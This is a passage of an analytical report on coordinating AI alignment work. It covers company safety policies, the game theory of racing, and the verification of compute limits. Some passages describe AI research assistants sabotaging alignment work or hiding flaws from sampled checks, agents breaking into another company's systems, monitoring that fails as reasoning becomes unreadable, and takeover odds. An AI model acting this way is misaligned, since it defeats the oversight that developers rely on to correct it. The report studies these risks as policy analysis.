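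The Human Genome Project began with a plan to map the genome and then sequence it piece by piece. In 1997, James Weber and Eugene Myers proposed shredding the whole genome at once and reassembling it by computer. The public project kept its original method. The next year, the biologist Craig Venter started a private company, Celera, which aimed to sequence the genome in about three years using the whole-genome method. The public project brought its schedule forward, and the two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000.

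Celera, the outsider, tested a method that the planners had turned down and made them hurry. But it also used data that the public project was releasing daily, so its draft doesn't show that the new method would have worked alone. The episode is better evidence for having a rival to a plan than for having no plan. Other researchers didn't finish the last 8% of the genome until 2022.

President Nixon asked for the war on cancer in January 1971 and compared it with splitting the atom and landing on the moon. Some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976. But researchers didn't find the first cancer-causing mutation in a human gene until the early 1980s, so in 1971 nobody could have drawn up a sensible list of steps towards a cure. One large programme looked for viruses that cause human cancers, but viruses turned out to cause only a minority of them. The programme also illustrates the objection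 about planners' power. In 1974 a committee under the biologist Norton Zinder criticised it because some of the people who ran it also received its contracts.

The programme's work on viruses still gave biologists tools that later helped them understand cancer genes and HIV. Cancer deaths did eventually fall, though in large part because people smoked less. The war on cancer is also an imperfect test of planning, since much of its money went to projects that scientists proposed themselves.

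The cases suggest that central direction works when people understand the basic science and can tell whether they have succeeded, but three cases are too few to establish this. Governments tend to start such projects when a problem looks ready to be solved, so the successes may owe more to timing than to planning. All three projects also had a great deal of money, which would probably have produced results under almost any arrangement.

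### What large teams are good at

Studies of ordinary science have much bigger samples, although they don't compare planned research with unplanned research directly. In the best-known one, Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They wanted to know whether later work treated each item as a new starting point or as an addition to what came before. For papers, the measure is

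D = (f − b) / (f + b + r),

where *f* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *r* is the number that cite only the references. If the three numbers are 60, 20 and 20, *D* is 0.4. A score near 1 means that people stopped citing the older work, and a score near −1 means that they kept citing it alongside the new paper.

As teams grew from one person to fifty, scores on this measure fell by about 70 percentiles for papers, 50 for software and 30 for patents. Most of the difference remained when the same people moved between small and large teams, so the pattern isn't only due to unconventional people preferring to work alone. Large teams built more on recent, popular work and got attention sooner.

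Part of the result may come from the measure itself. Large teams may write longer reference lists, which give later authors more chances to cite one of those references together with the paper, and this lowers *D*. *D* also doesn't measure whether a paper is right or useful. Finishing the genome was valuable even though it developed an existing idea.

James Evans, who co-wrote the study, told UChicago News in *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* that funders should act like venture capitalists and pay for many small, "largely disconnected" efforts, most of which will fail. His advice goes further than the data, because a team of any size can follow someone else's plan or choose its own direction. The sociologist Jason Owen-Smith took a more moderate view in The Scientist. He wants large teams to strengthen existing ideas and small ones to take risks, and thinks the useful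 question is how to get the right mix. Someone has to consider that question for the whole field, which is a modest form of planning.

### Which case does alignment resemble?

As a whole, alignment looks most like cancer research in 1971. Researchers don't agree on what the central difficulty is, whether today's methods will work on much stronger systems, or what would count as a solution. Alignment differs from all three cases in that a failed final attempt might leave nobody to try again, whereas the people who built the bomb could test one in the desert first.

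Some alignment work seems more like sequencing the genome. A device to verify what a data centre is doing has a clear purpose, and engineers can test whether it works. The same goes for protecting models from theft and for running standard tests on every new system. A plan with deadlines and assigned teams would probably serve these projects better than leaving them to people's personal interests.

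A planner can also improve the less understood parts without choosing between approaches. Suppose safety needs both a technical method and a way to get developers to adopt it. Ten teams are available, and each has an independent 20% chance of solving the part it works on. If eight teams choose the method and two choose adoption, the chance of solving both is 30%. With five teams on each, it is 45%. The planner only has to decide how many teams work on each part. The teams can choose their own approaches, and Hayek and Polanyi's arguments are strongest for that choice.

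AI systems that do research could change this calculation. If companies can run thousands of them, this would ease the shortage of people that makes a planner want to concentrate on a favourite approach, and the field could try hundreds of approaches. But copies of one model have had the same training, so a thousand of them could all overlook the same flaw or, if the model is misaligned, all hide it. Their attempts would be strongly correlated, as in the lower rows of the table above, and adding more copies would hardly raise the chance of success. To get attempts that fail for different reasons, developers might have to use models with different training and keep some humans working on approaches that none of the models had suggested.

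## What plans exist now, and do they add up?

By late 2026, AI companies, independent researchers and government bodies had published plans for making advanced AI safe. Most cover the work of one person or organization, and nobody designed them to fit together.

### What the companies have published

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sets out one of the broadest technical approaches. It sorts severe harms into four groups. In misuse, a person uses an AI to do harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly does something its developer didn't want. In mistakes, the AI causes harm without knowing it. In structural risks, harm comes from interactions among many people and systems, with no single one at fault. The approach deals only with misuse and misalignment.

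The company wants two lines of defence against misalignment. It first tries to train a model that behaves well, partly by having AI systems help people judge answers they couldn't judge alone. In case this training has failed, it also restricts what the model can reach and monitors what it does. Shah and colleagues sketch how a developer could combine the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers already write safety cases for nuclear plants.

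The approach depends on AI not making large, sudden jumps in ability when developers add only a little more computing power or research effort. If that holds, developers can find a problem in one system before they build a much stronger one. Soares would reject this assumption because he expects abilities to carry over suddenly to many new areas. Even if the assumption is right, ability could still rise quickly if research effort did. If AI took over much of the research, effort could grow tenfold in a year, and testers would have to fit several years of careful checking into a few months.

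Shah and colleagues give no schedule. Google DeepMind sets the capability levels that call for stronger protection in a separate document, its Frontier Safety Framework. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, welcomed an update to the framework that added misalignment and models used inside the company. But they couldn't tell which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

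Anthropic's plan is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks. The company rewrote it in February 2026, dropping an earlier promise to pause, and by July it had reached version 3.4. The policy now centres on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists the company's safety goals, and Risk Reports, which estimate the danger from the models it has deployed. A separate chapter contains recommendations for the whole industry.

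In April, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had met two goals from the roadmap by launching some ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how keeping data differently could improve its safeguards. Both are real steps, but a company can take them without making any model safer. Anthropic has since replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects. It also lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

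The policy's best-known trigger, AI that makes two years of progress in one, needed clarifying within weeks of the rewrite. Anthropic explained that it meant a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and not a doubling of researchers' productivity. The two can differ a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that progress depends equally on research labour and computing power, so that

rate of progress = √(labour × computing power).

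If AI doubles researchers' productivity and computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by only about 41%. Productivity would have to quadruple to reach the threshold. An observer who measured productivity would therefore give a warning much earlier than one who measured capabilities.

Anthropic was already struggling with such judgements before it rewrote the policy. In February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old policy's research threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

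GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, defends the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't keep. But it worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Even if Anthropic follows the policy perfectly, it will have managed only the risk from its own models. The policy isn't a programme for solving alignment, though the roadmap includes some research.

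OpenAI changed its plans a great deal in the second half of 2026. In July, agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI hopes these documents will grow into full safety cases, but admits that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

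*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure. The training team explains how it has reduced the risk of misalignment, contained the model and set up monitoring. Someone else writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the team's argument, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If someone discovers a flaw that undermines the case, OpenAI is supposed to have a plan ready for pausing every run the flaw affects.

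These triggers are unusually concrete, since anyone with access to the logs could check whether an alert went unanswered. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. OpenAI filled much of that gap in November with *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage.

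Both sets of rules build on the Preparedness Framework, which defines the levels of danger that matter to OpenAI. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company was rewriting it by August because most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that all developers, not only OpenAI, accept limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. For the first, they would have to show that people can still monitor what their models do. The idea builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,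 published eight days earlier, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports.

To set the thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, then over *N* tokens

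perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better predictions give a lower perplexity.

Companies can't directly compare their models' perplexities, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, but one company's tokens average four letters and the other's average five. If the first model has a perplexity of 5, the second has 5^(5/4), or about 7.5, and looks much worse. Companies could correct for this by measuring prediction per letter, but they would also have to agree on a text that none of their models had seen in training.

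According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become far more capable without its score changing. This is a serious weakness in a trigger, so the proposal would have to rely heavily on its other tests.

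### What independent researchers propose

In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, published *What's the short timeline plan?*, which asks what people would do if they had only two or three years. The post assumes that by 2027 an AI will be able to replace a top researcher at an AI company. Hobbhahn wrote it because he couldn't find a detailed public plan for that case, and he hoped others would improve on his. The assumption has held up fairly well. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that AI agents could do some research tasks that take skilled people several days.

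Hobbhahn's minimum is that nobody can steal the models and that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research isn't secretly working against its developers. He sorts the work into two layers. The more urgent one includes keeping models' written reasoning honest and readable, improving monitoring and security, and finding ways to use a model safely even if it is misaligned. Deeper research, such as interpretability, comes second because he doesn't want the plan to depend on a breakthrough. He doesn't say who should do each part or what should happen if the minimum isn't met in time.

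In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes what different levels of political will would allow. He guesses how likely each level is, and how likely an AI takeover would be at that level. He adds a case E, in which hardly anybody with influence is trying to reduce the risk.

| Plan | Situation | Time for safety work | Chance of this situation | Chance of AI takeover in it |
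|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement | About 10 years | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government makes protecting its companies' lead a top priority | 1 to 3 years | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading company will spend much of its lead on safety | 2 to 9 months | 25% | 20% |
| D | The company won't, but 10 to 30 of its staff take the risk seriously | Very little | 45% | 45% |
| E | Hardly anyone inside is trying | None | 15% | 75% |

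Multiplying each pair of chances and adding the results gives an overall risk of about 38%. If campaigners moved ten percentage points of probability from D to C, the overall risk would fall by 2.5 points, compared with only 0.6 points for the same shift from B to A. These are one person's guesses, and they don't show how hard either shift would be, but they explain why someone who wants a treaty might still work on persuading a single company.

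Greenblatt's plan has branches, but they depend more on the situation people find themselves in than on test results. Unusually, it also includes a plan for failure. In Plan D, the concerned staff have about 3% of the company's computing power, so they have to pick measures that need few resources and don't slow anyone down. In late 2026 the leading companies seem to be between Plans C and D. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September for safety work, and Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, a shorter period than the shortest lead Greenblatt considers in Plan C.

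### Agendas that rivals share

More than 100 researchers and officials, including some from American and Chinese institutions, met in Singapore in April 2025. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after they are built. The *Consensus* seeks research that competitors would want to share, such as better ways to measure a danger they all face. Agreement was possible partly because the document only lists topics. It sets no deadlines and commits nobody to work on any item.

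Governments have also funded a shared summary of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, chairs the work, and more than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the independent experts had the final say on its content. A planner could start from the report, because people who disagree about policy can still cite the same facts. Its mandate is to gather evidence, not to tell governments what to do, so it isn't itself a plan.

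The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research, in July 2025. It started with about £15 million and a list of research problems from several disciplines, including cryptography, economics and the theory of computation. The institute hoped to attract people who had never worked on AI. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, with OpenAI and Microsoft among the contributors, and the institute had chosen 60 projects in eight countries.

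Of these three, only the Alignment Project can pay people to take on dull problems that nobody would otherwise choose. But neither its grant holders nor the people working from the Singapore list can make an AI company use their results.

### Letting AI do the alignment research

Many of these plans assume that AI systems will do much of the alignment research. Hobbhahn builds his whole schedule around when they start. Lehane says OpenAI is aiming for automated researchers that work on both capabilities and alignment under human supervision, with each generation of AI helping to make the next one safer. Google DeepMind's first line of defence uses AI to help people supervise AI.

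Speed alone doesn't make this work, since the same systems can speed up capabilities research. Suppose the alignment work still to do would take humans *S* years, and the capabilities work that separates us from the point of no return would take them *D* years. If AI multiplies the speed of alignment research by *a* and of capabilities research by *c*, alignment finishes first only when

S/a < D/c, or a/c > S/D.

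If *S* is 10 and *D* is 4, AI has to speed up alignment at least two and a half times as much as it speeds up capabilities. If it made both ten times faster, alignment would take one year, but the point of no return would arrive in about five months.

A developer can escape this by halting capabilities work and keeping its AI researchers on alignment. In Greenblatt's Plan C, the leading company can do this for two to nine months. At ten times human speed, that gives 1.7 to 7.5 years of human work, still less than the ten years in the example. Experiments that take a fixed amount of calendar time would reduce it further. So plans that rely on automated research also need a decision about who stops which work, and for how long.

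There is some direct evidence on how good the automated researchers are. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study that gave them ten target failures, each a specific problem to work on, and compared them with 28 human researchers on seven of the ten. Scores on the other three are harder to interpret, because readers can't tell what a competent person would have achieved on the same task.

The human sample is also so small that a narrow win or loss on a single failure means almost nothing. If the 28 people were divided evenly among the seven failures, each failure had four of them. An AI no better than a randomly chosen participant would then have a one in five chance of coming first on any given failure. It could easily come first on one or two of the seven by luck, but it would come first on four or more only about 3% of the time.

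A harder problem is that people chose the target failures beforehand. Once somebody has named a failure and decided how to measure success, most of the conceptual work is done. An AI can then try many ideas quickly and keep whatever scores best. But if alignment fails, the cause may be a problem that nobody thought to name or knows how to measure well. A strong result on targets like these would support using AI for well-specified engineering, but it would be much less informative about whether to let AI choose what to study.

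The most important objection is that people have to trust the automated researchers. If a developer can already be sure that they are aligned, it has solved much of the problem they are supposed to solve. If it can't be sure, the AI might sabotage the research, as Alexander fears, or design the next system to share its aims. Sabotage would be harder to deal with than random mistakes. Checking a sample of the work shows how common random mistakes are, but an AI that knows which results people check can spoil only the others.

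Defenders of the approach answer that the first AI helpers needn't be fully aligned, only weak enough for people to supervise and strong enough to be useful. They add that the helpers' results can be easier to check than to produce. Redwood's work on controlling untrustworthy models aims to widen the range of models that meet both conditions. I expect the approach to work best for tasks with clear tests, such as finding a flaw in monitoring software, and worst for philosophical arguments that no experiment can settle.

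The approach also has to keep working from one generation of AI to the next. If each handover has a 95% chance of producing a trustworthy successor, ten in a row succeed only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 90% requires a 99% chance at each handover. A developer could improve the odds by testing between generations and going back when something looks wrong, provided the tests can detect the problem.

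### How outsiders grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Existential safety, which concerns whether a company is ready for catastrophic risks from very advanced AI, has four of the indicators. Each expert gave every company a letter grade in each area, measured it against a fixed standard and decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Future of Life Institute reports these results:

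| Company | Overall | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Existential safety was the weakest area across the industry. The best grade has barely changed since the previous edition, in December 2025, when no company scored above a D, according to The Independent. The reviewers called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". Several doubted the value of interpretability and of monitoring models' reasoning, because noticing a problem doesn't prevent it.

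The grades are expert opinions based mostly on public documents, so they partly measure how much a company discloses, and a company with good private plans could get a bad grade. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Still, it is hard to give the four much benefit of the doubt, because a plan that outsiders can't see can't be part of a shared plan.

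The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's later documents. OpenAI has since acted on at least one of the reviewers' recommendations, to assess the risks of using a model inside the company before broad internal use rather than afterwards. The reviewers also recommended that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding its Safety Advisory Group. The November rules are vaguer on this point, since OpenAI writes only that the group "may" review decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board oversees them.

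### Where the plans overlap and what is missing

The five kinds of plan described at the start of the report make the pattern easier to see.

| Plan | Problem list | Roadmap | Division of labour | Branching plan | Binding agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's technical approach | Yes | Partly | No | In a separate framework | No |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Partly | Yes, for itself | Inside the company | Yes | No |
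| OpenAI's safety cases and stage reviews | Partly | Yes, for each model | Inside the company | Yes | No |
| Hobbhahn's short-timeline plan | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Greenblatt's Plans A to D | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Only in Plan A |
| Singapore Consensus | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Alignment Project | Yes | No | Through grants | No | No |

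There are many lists of research problems, and most include monitoring, testing for dangerous abilities and limiting the damage from a misaligned model. Much of the monitoring depends on models writing down their reasoning in a form people can follow. OpenAI reports that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Losing readable reasoning would undermine Hobbhahn's most urgent layer and OpenAI's first proposed threshold, as well as other plans that had seemed independent of them.

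Division of labour is much rarer. Anthropic and OpenAI assign responsibilities to their own staff, and the Alignment Project can steer the people it funds, but nobody assigns work across the field.

The triggers don't match either. Anthropic watches the rate of AI progress, OpenAI proposes perplexity and monitorability, and Greenblatt looks at political will. One company could reach its threshold and slow down while another with an equally dangerous model had not yet reached its threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with policies of this kind, and these policies at least give the companies a common vocabulary. The index's reviewers urged four of its nine companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, to publish a full safety framework.

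The company plans also give clearer guidance on when to stop than on what to do next. If OpenAI's chief scientist vetoes a training run, that run can't do harm, but somebody still has to find a safer method. The veto would do more good if the company had already decided which research to do during the pause, how much computing power to give it, and what result would justify starting again. Without those decisions, a long pause could end because people had lost patience.

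Most of the plans stop before a world with superintelligence has become stable. Google DeepMind's approach leaves structural risks to other work, and Hobbhahn's minimum goal is only a trustworthy automated researcher. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that people who reject handing the future over to AI have not offered a good alternative, even if alignment succeeds. He thinks it would be reckless to keep building superintelligence without one. Altman and Brockman accept that a perfectly aligned AI could still escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they don't propose how it should decide.

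## Can rival companies and states carry out a shared plan?

Even if the existing plans fitted together, rivals would have to carry them out. A company will hesitate to delay a training run if it suspects that its competitors won't delay theirs. States have this problem too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper on checking what data centres do, quotes US Vice President JD Vance as saying he didn't know whether to pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause.

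### A game with two players

Suppose two developers (companies or states) each choose between being careful and racing. The invented numbers show how good each outcome is for the developer whose choice is on the left.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Suppose first that racing against a careful rival pays 3. Each player then does best by doing whatever the other does. If *p* is the chance that the rival is careful, care pays 4p on average, and racing pays

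3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

Being careful is the better choice when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above two thirds. A player who is 60% sure that its rival will be careful will still race, even though both would rather be careful together. So two well-meaning developers can end up racing simply because they doubt each other.

If racing against a careful rival yields 5, trust no longer helps. Racing then yields 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from being careful, however large *p* is. Each player races even if it is certain that the other will be careful, so both get 2 instead of 4.

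The developers' beliefs about alignment partly determine which game they are in. A developer values winning a hurried race at 5 if it thinks the winner would control its superintelligence, but at 3 or less if it expects the winner to lose control. Alignment researchers could therefore help coordination by showing convincingly that hurried methods fail, even before they have better ones.

More players make trust harder. Suppose one racer is enough to spoil the outcome for everyone, and each rival has an independent 90% chance of being careful. A developer with three rivals can be 73% sure that they will all be careful. With four rivals, that falls to 66%, just below the two thirds the developer needs.

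### What verification changes

Now suppose the developers sign an agreement under which a player who races against a careful rival loses 4 if inspectors catch it. If they catch half of all cheats, cheating costs 2 on average, and the payoff of 5 falls to 3. Careful players can then do better than racers, provided they trust each other enough. If *d* is the chance of detection, care is the better choice when

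p > 2/(1 + 4d).

| Chance of detection | What racing against a careful rival pays | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | Care is never better |
| 25% | 4 | Care is never better, but equals racing at complete trust |
| 50% | 3 | 67% |
| 75% | 2 | 50% |
| 100% | 1 | 40% |

So inspectors don't have to catch every cheat, but somebody must be willing to impose the penalty. If nobody will, even perfect detection leaves the payoff at 5.

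Early detection can still help without a penalty, because the careful player can speed up before it falls far behind. Suppose this raises its payoff against a racer from 0 to 1. In the game where racing against a careful rival has a payoff of 3, the trust it needs then drops from two thirds to a half.

### What inspectors can check

An agreement can only limit things that inspectors can recognise. A ban on dangerous AI would be the most direct rule, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this as intractable for now because people understand the dangers too poorly. It instead uses large training runs as a proxy for dangerous AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that proving a developer has obeyed a technical rule doesn't prove that the rule makes anyone safer.

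New chips are the easiest thing to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production, which takes place at only a handful of sites.

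Chips that people already own are harder to find. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, but that would still leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

Whether anyone could find a hidden data centre depends on its size. The table gives size as the number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, that would provide the same computing power.

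| H100-equivalents | Power needed | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment on a small building, which satellites mostly detect |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a single test on satellite images. The classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the limit applies only if nobody is hiding the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined state could keep sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents secret.

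Once inspectors know about a data centre, they still have to find out what it is being used for. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These could start with little preparation, though it is unclear how well they would work. Until engineers have done much more work on the equipment, cheats could probably get round it.

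More recent papers describe a similar gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as ready to use now, but the most demanding audits, which include destroying hardware samples to examine them and watching continuously for deception, are not yet feasible. The method in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* records a cluster's traffic without processors that both sides trust. This would remove one obstacle between rivals, but inspectors would still have to work out from the record whether the computation was allowed.

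The limit on training determines how much a hidden site matters. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at most. If a training run achieves 40% of that, *n* chips reach a limit of *L* operations in

L / (n × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

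Some published proposals would forbid training runs above 10²⁷ operations, and a draft treaty from MIRI would forbid runs above 10²⁴. The higher limit is much easier to verify, because only a very large hidden site could break it in a reasonable time, but it permits runs a thousand times larger. It would also be hard to keep in place, because the computing power needed for a given ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year.

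Limits on algorithm research are the hardest to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that monitoring declared chips cannot rule out progress on algorithms in small secret data centres. Users of monitored chips might also disguise forbidden work as permitted work, much as people trick a chatbot's safety filter.

A promise to do good alignment research is harder to check than a promise not to start a large training run. Suppose rivals agreed to spend a third of their computing power on alignment. Inspectors might eventually confirm how much power each experiment used, but the parties would have to agree on which experiments count as alignment research, and many experiments on how models learn serve both alignment and capabilities.

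### The nuclear precedent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a useful precedent because civilian nuclear technology can also help a state build a bomb. States without nuclear weapons make a legally binding promise not to acquire them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear sites. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today only nine do. The treaty isn't the only reason so few do, since some countries gave up the idea under pressure from allies or because bombs were expensive, but it gave the others more reason to believe that their neighbours had given it up too.

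The IAEA's best-known failure was in Iraq, where its inspectors regularly visited declared sites during the 1980s but missed a secret weapons programme, run partly at the same complex they were inspecting. They learned of it only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the IAEA adopted stronger rules that let inspectors look for undeclared activity in countries that accept the rules. An AI agreement would have the same weakness as the earlier inspections if inspectors monitored only declared data centres.

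Some differences make AI harder to control by treaty than nuclear weapons. The IAEA counts eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount stays fixed, while new methods cut the computing needed to train an equally capable AI model to about a third each year. Nuclear work often leaves traces that inspectors can pick up with a swab, but a training run leaves no such traces outside the building. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also let five powers keep their arsenals, so the United States and the Soviet Union were mainly agreeing to restrain other countries, whereas an AI agreement would have to restrain the leaders themselves. Countries first signed the treaty almost seven years after a United Nations resolution called for one, which is longer than the time left under several of the AI forecasts.

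### Could coordination backfire?

Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the AI group EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would make the danger worse. She thought governments were very unlikely to achieve a global pause, and that it would be bad if they did.

One of her reasons was that alignment researchers need strong models to experiment on. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, she wrote, they had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, and their theories had mostly failed. She expected a pause to bring back that kind of stagnation.

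Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, partly agrees with Belrose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that slowing down in 2023 made little sense, because studying the alignment of that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are so informative that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, Belrose's objection is much weaker now than when she made it. It would become somewhat stronger again in a long pause, once researchers had learned most of what they could from existing models.

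Belrose also warned about a build-up of computing power, often called an overhang. Suppose the computing power available for a training run triples each year, and better algorithms triple what a developer can do with it. Effective computing power then grows ninefold a year. If governments forbid larger training runs for two years and do nothing else, the first run afterwards can use 81 times as much effective computing power as the last one before. Developers would have reached that level by then anyway, so the pause would gain almost no time. It would also keep developers from building the systems in between, which researchers could have studied.

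The size of the jump depends on what the agreement covers. If it also stops the supply of computing power from growing, better algorithms alone produce a ninefold jump. If it stops algorithms from improving as well, there is no jump. Companies would probably buy fewer chips anyway if they couldn't use them for bigger runs, though demand for running existing models would sustain chip production. The overhang is therefore a good argument against a pause that covers only training.

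Another objection is that careful developers would lose their lead. If a company that is six months ahead pauses for nine months, it will be three months behind when it resumes. If its rival is less careful, the pause will have put that rival in front. This is a strong objection to long pauses by one company or country, but a much weaker one to a pause that is shorter than the lead, or one that the rival joins and inspectors can check.

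Belrose's last objection was that the global government needed to enforce a pause could become a permanent tyranny. In the discussion under her essay, she put the chance of this at about 30 to 40% if the effort to stop AI worked, compared with 1 to 2% for an existential catastrophe from failed alignment. If those figures are right, a global pause would add far more risk than it removed. If MIRI's estimate of a more than 90% chance of extinction is right, a pause would remove more risk than it added. Greenblatt's guesses lie in between. In his table, the risk of AI takeover is 7% under a strong international agreement and 38% overall, a difference about as large as the risk of tyranny that Belrose expects.

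Her figure for tyranny assumes that enforcement would probably need a global government. Her critics replied that states had contained nuclear weapons fairly well with an ordinary treaty and inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest ways to limit the inspectors' power, such as inspecting only large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Ignoring small sites would make the regime less intrusive but easier to cheat. Racing also risks tyranny, because whoever wins might use superintelligence to dominate everyone else.

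### A treaty or a shared stake

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes strict limits. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Further training of an existing model could use at most 10²³ operations. Owners would have to keep any group of more than 16 H100s in a monitored facility.

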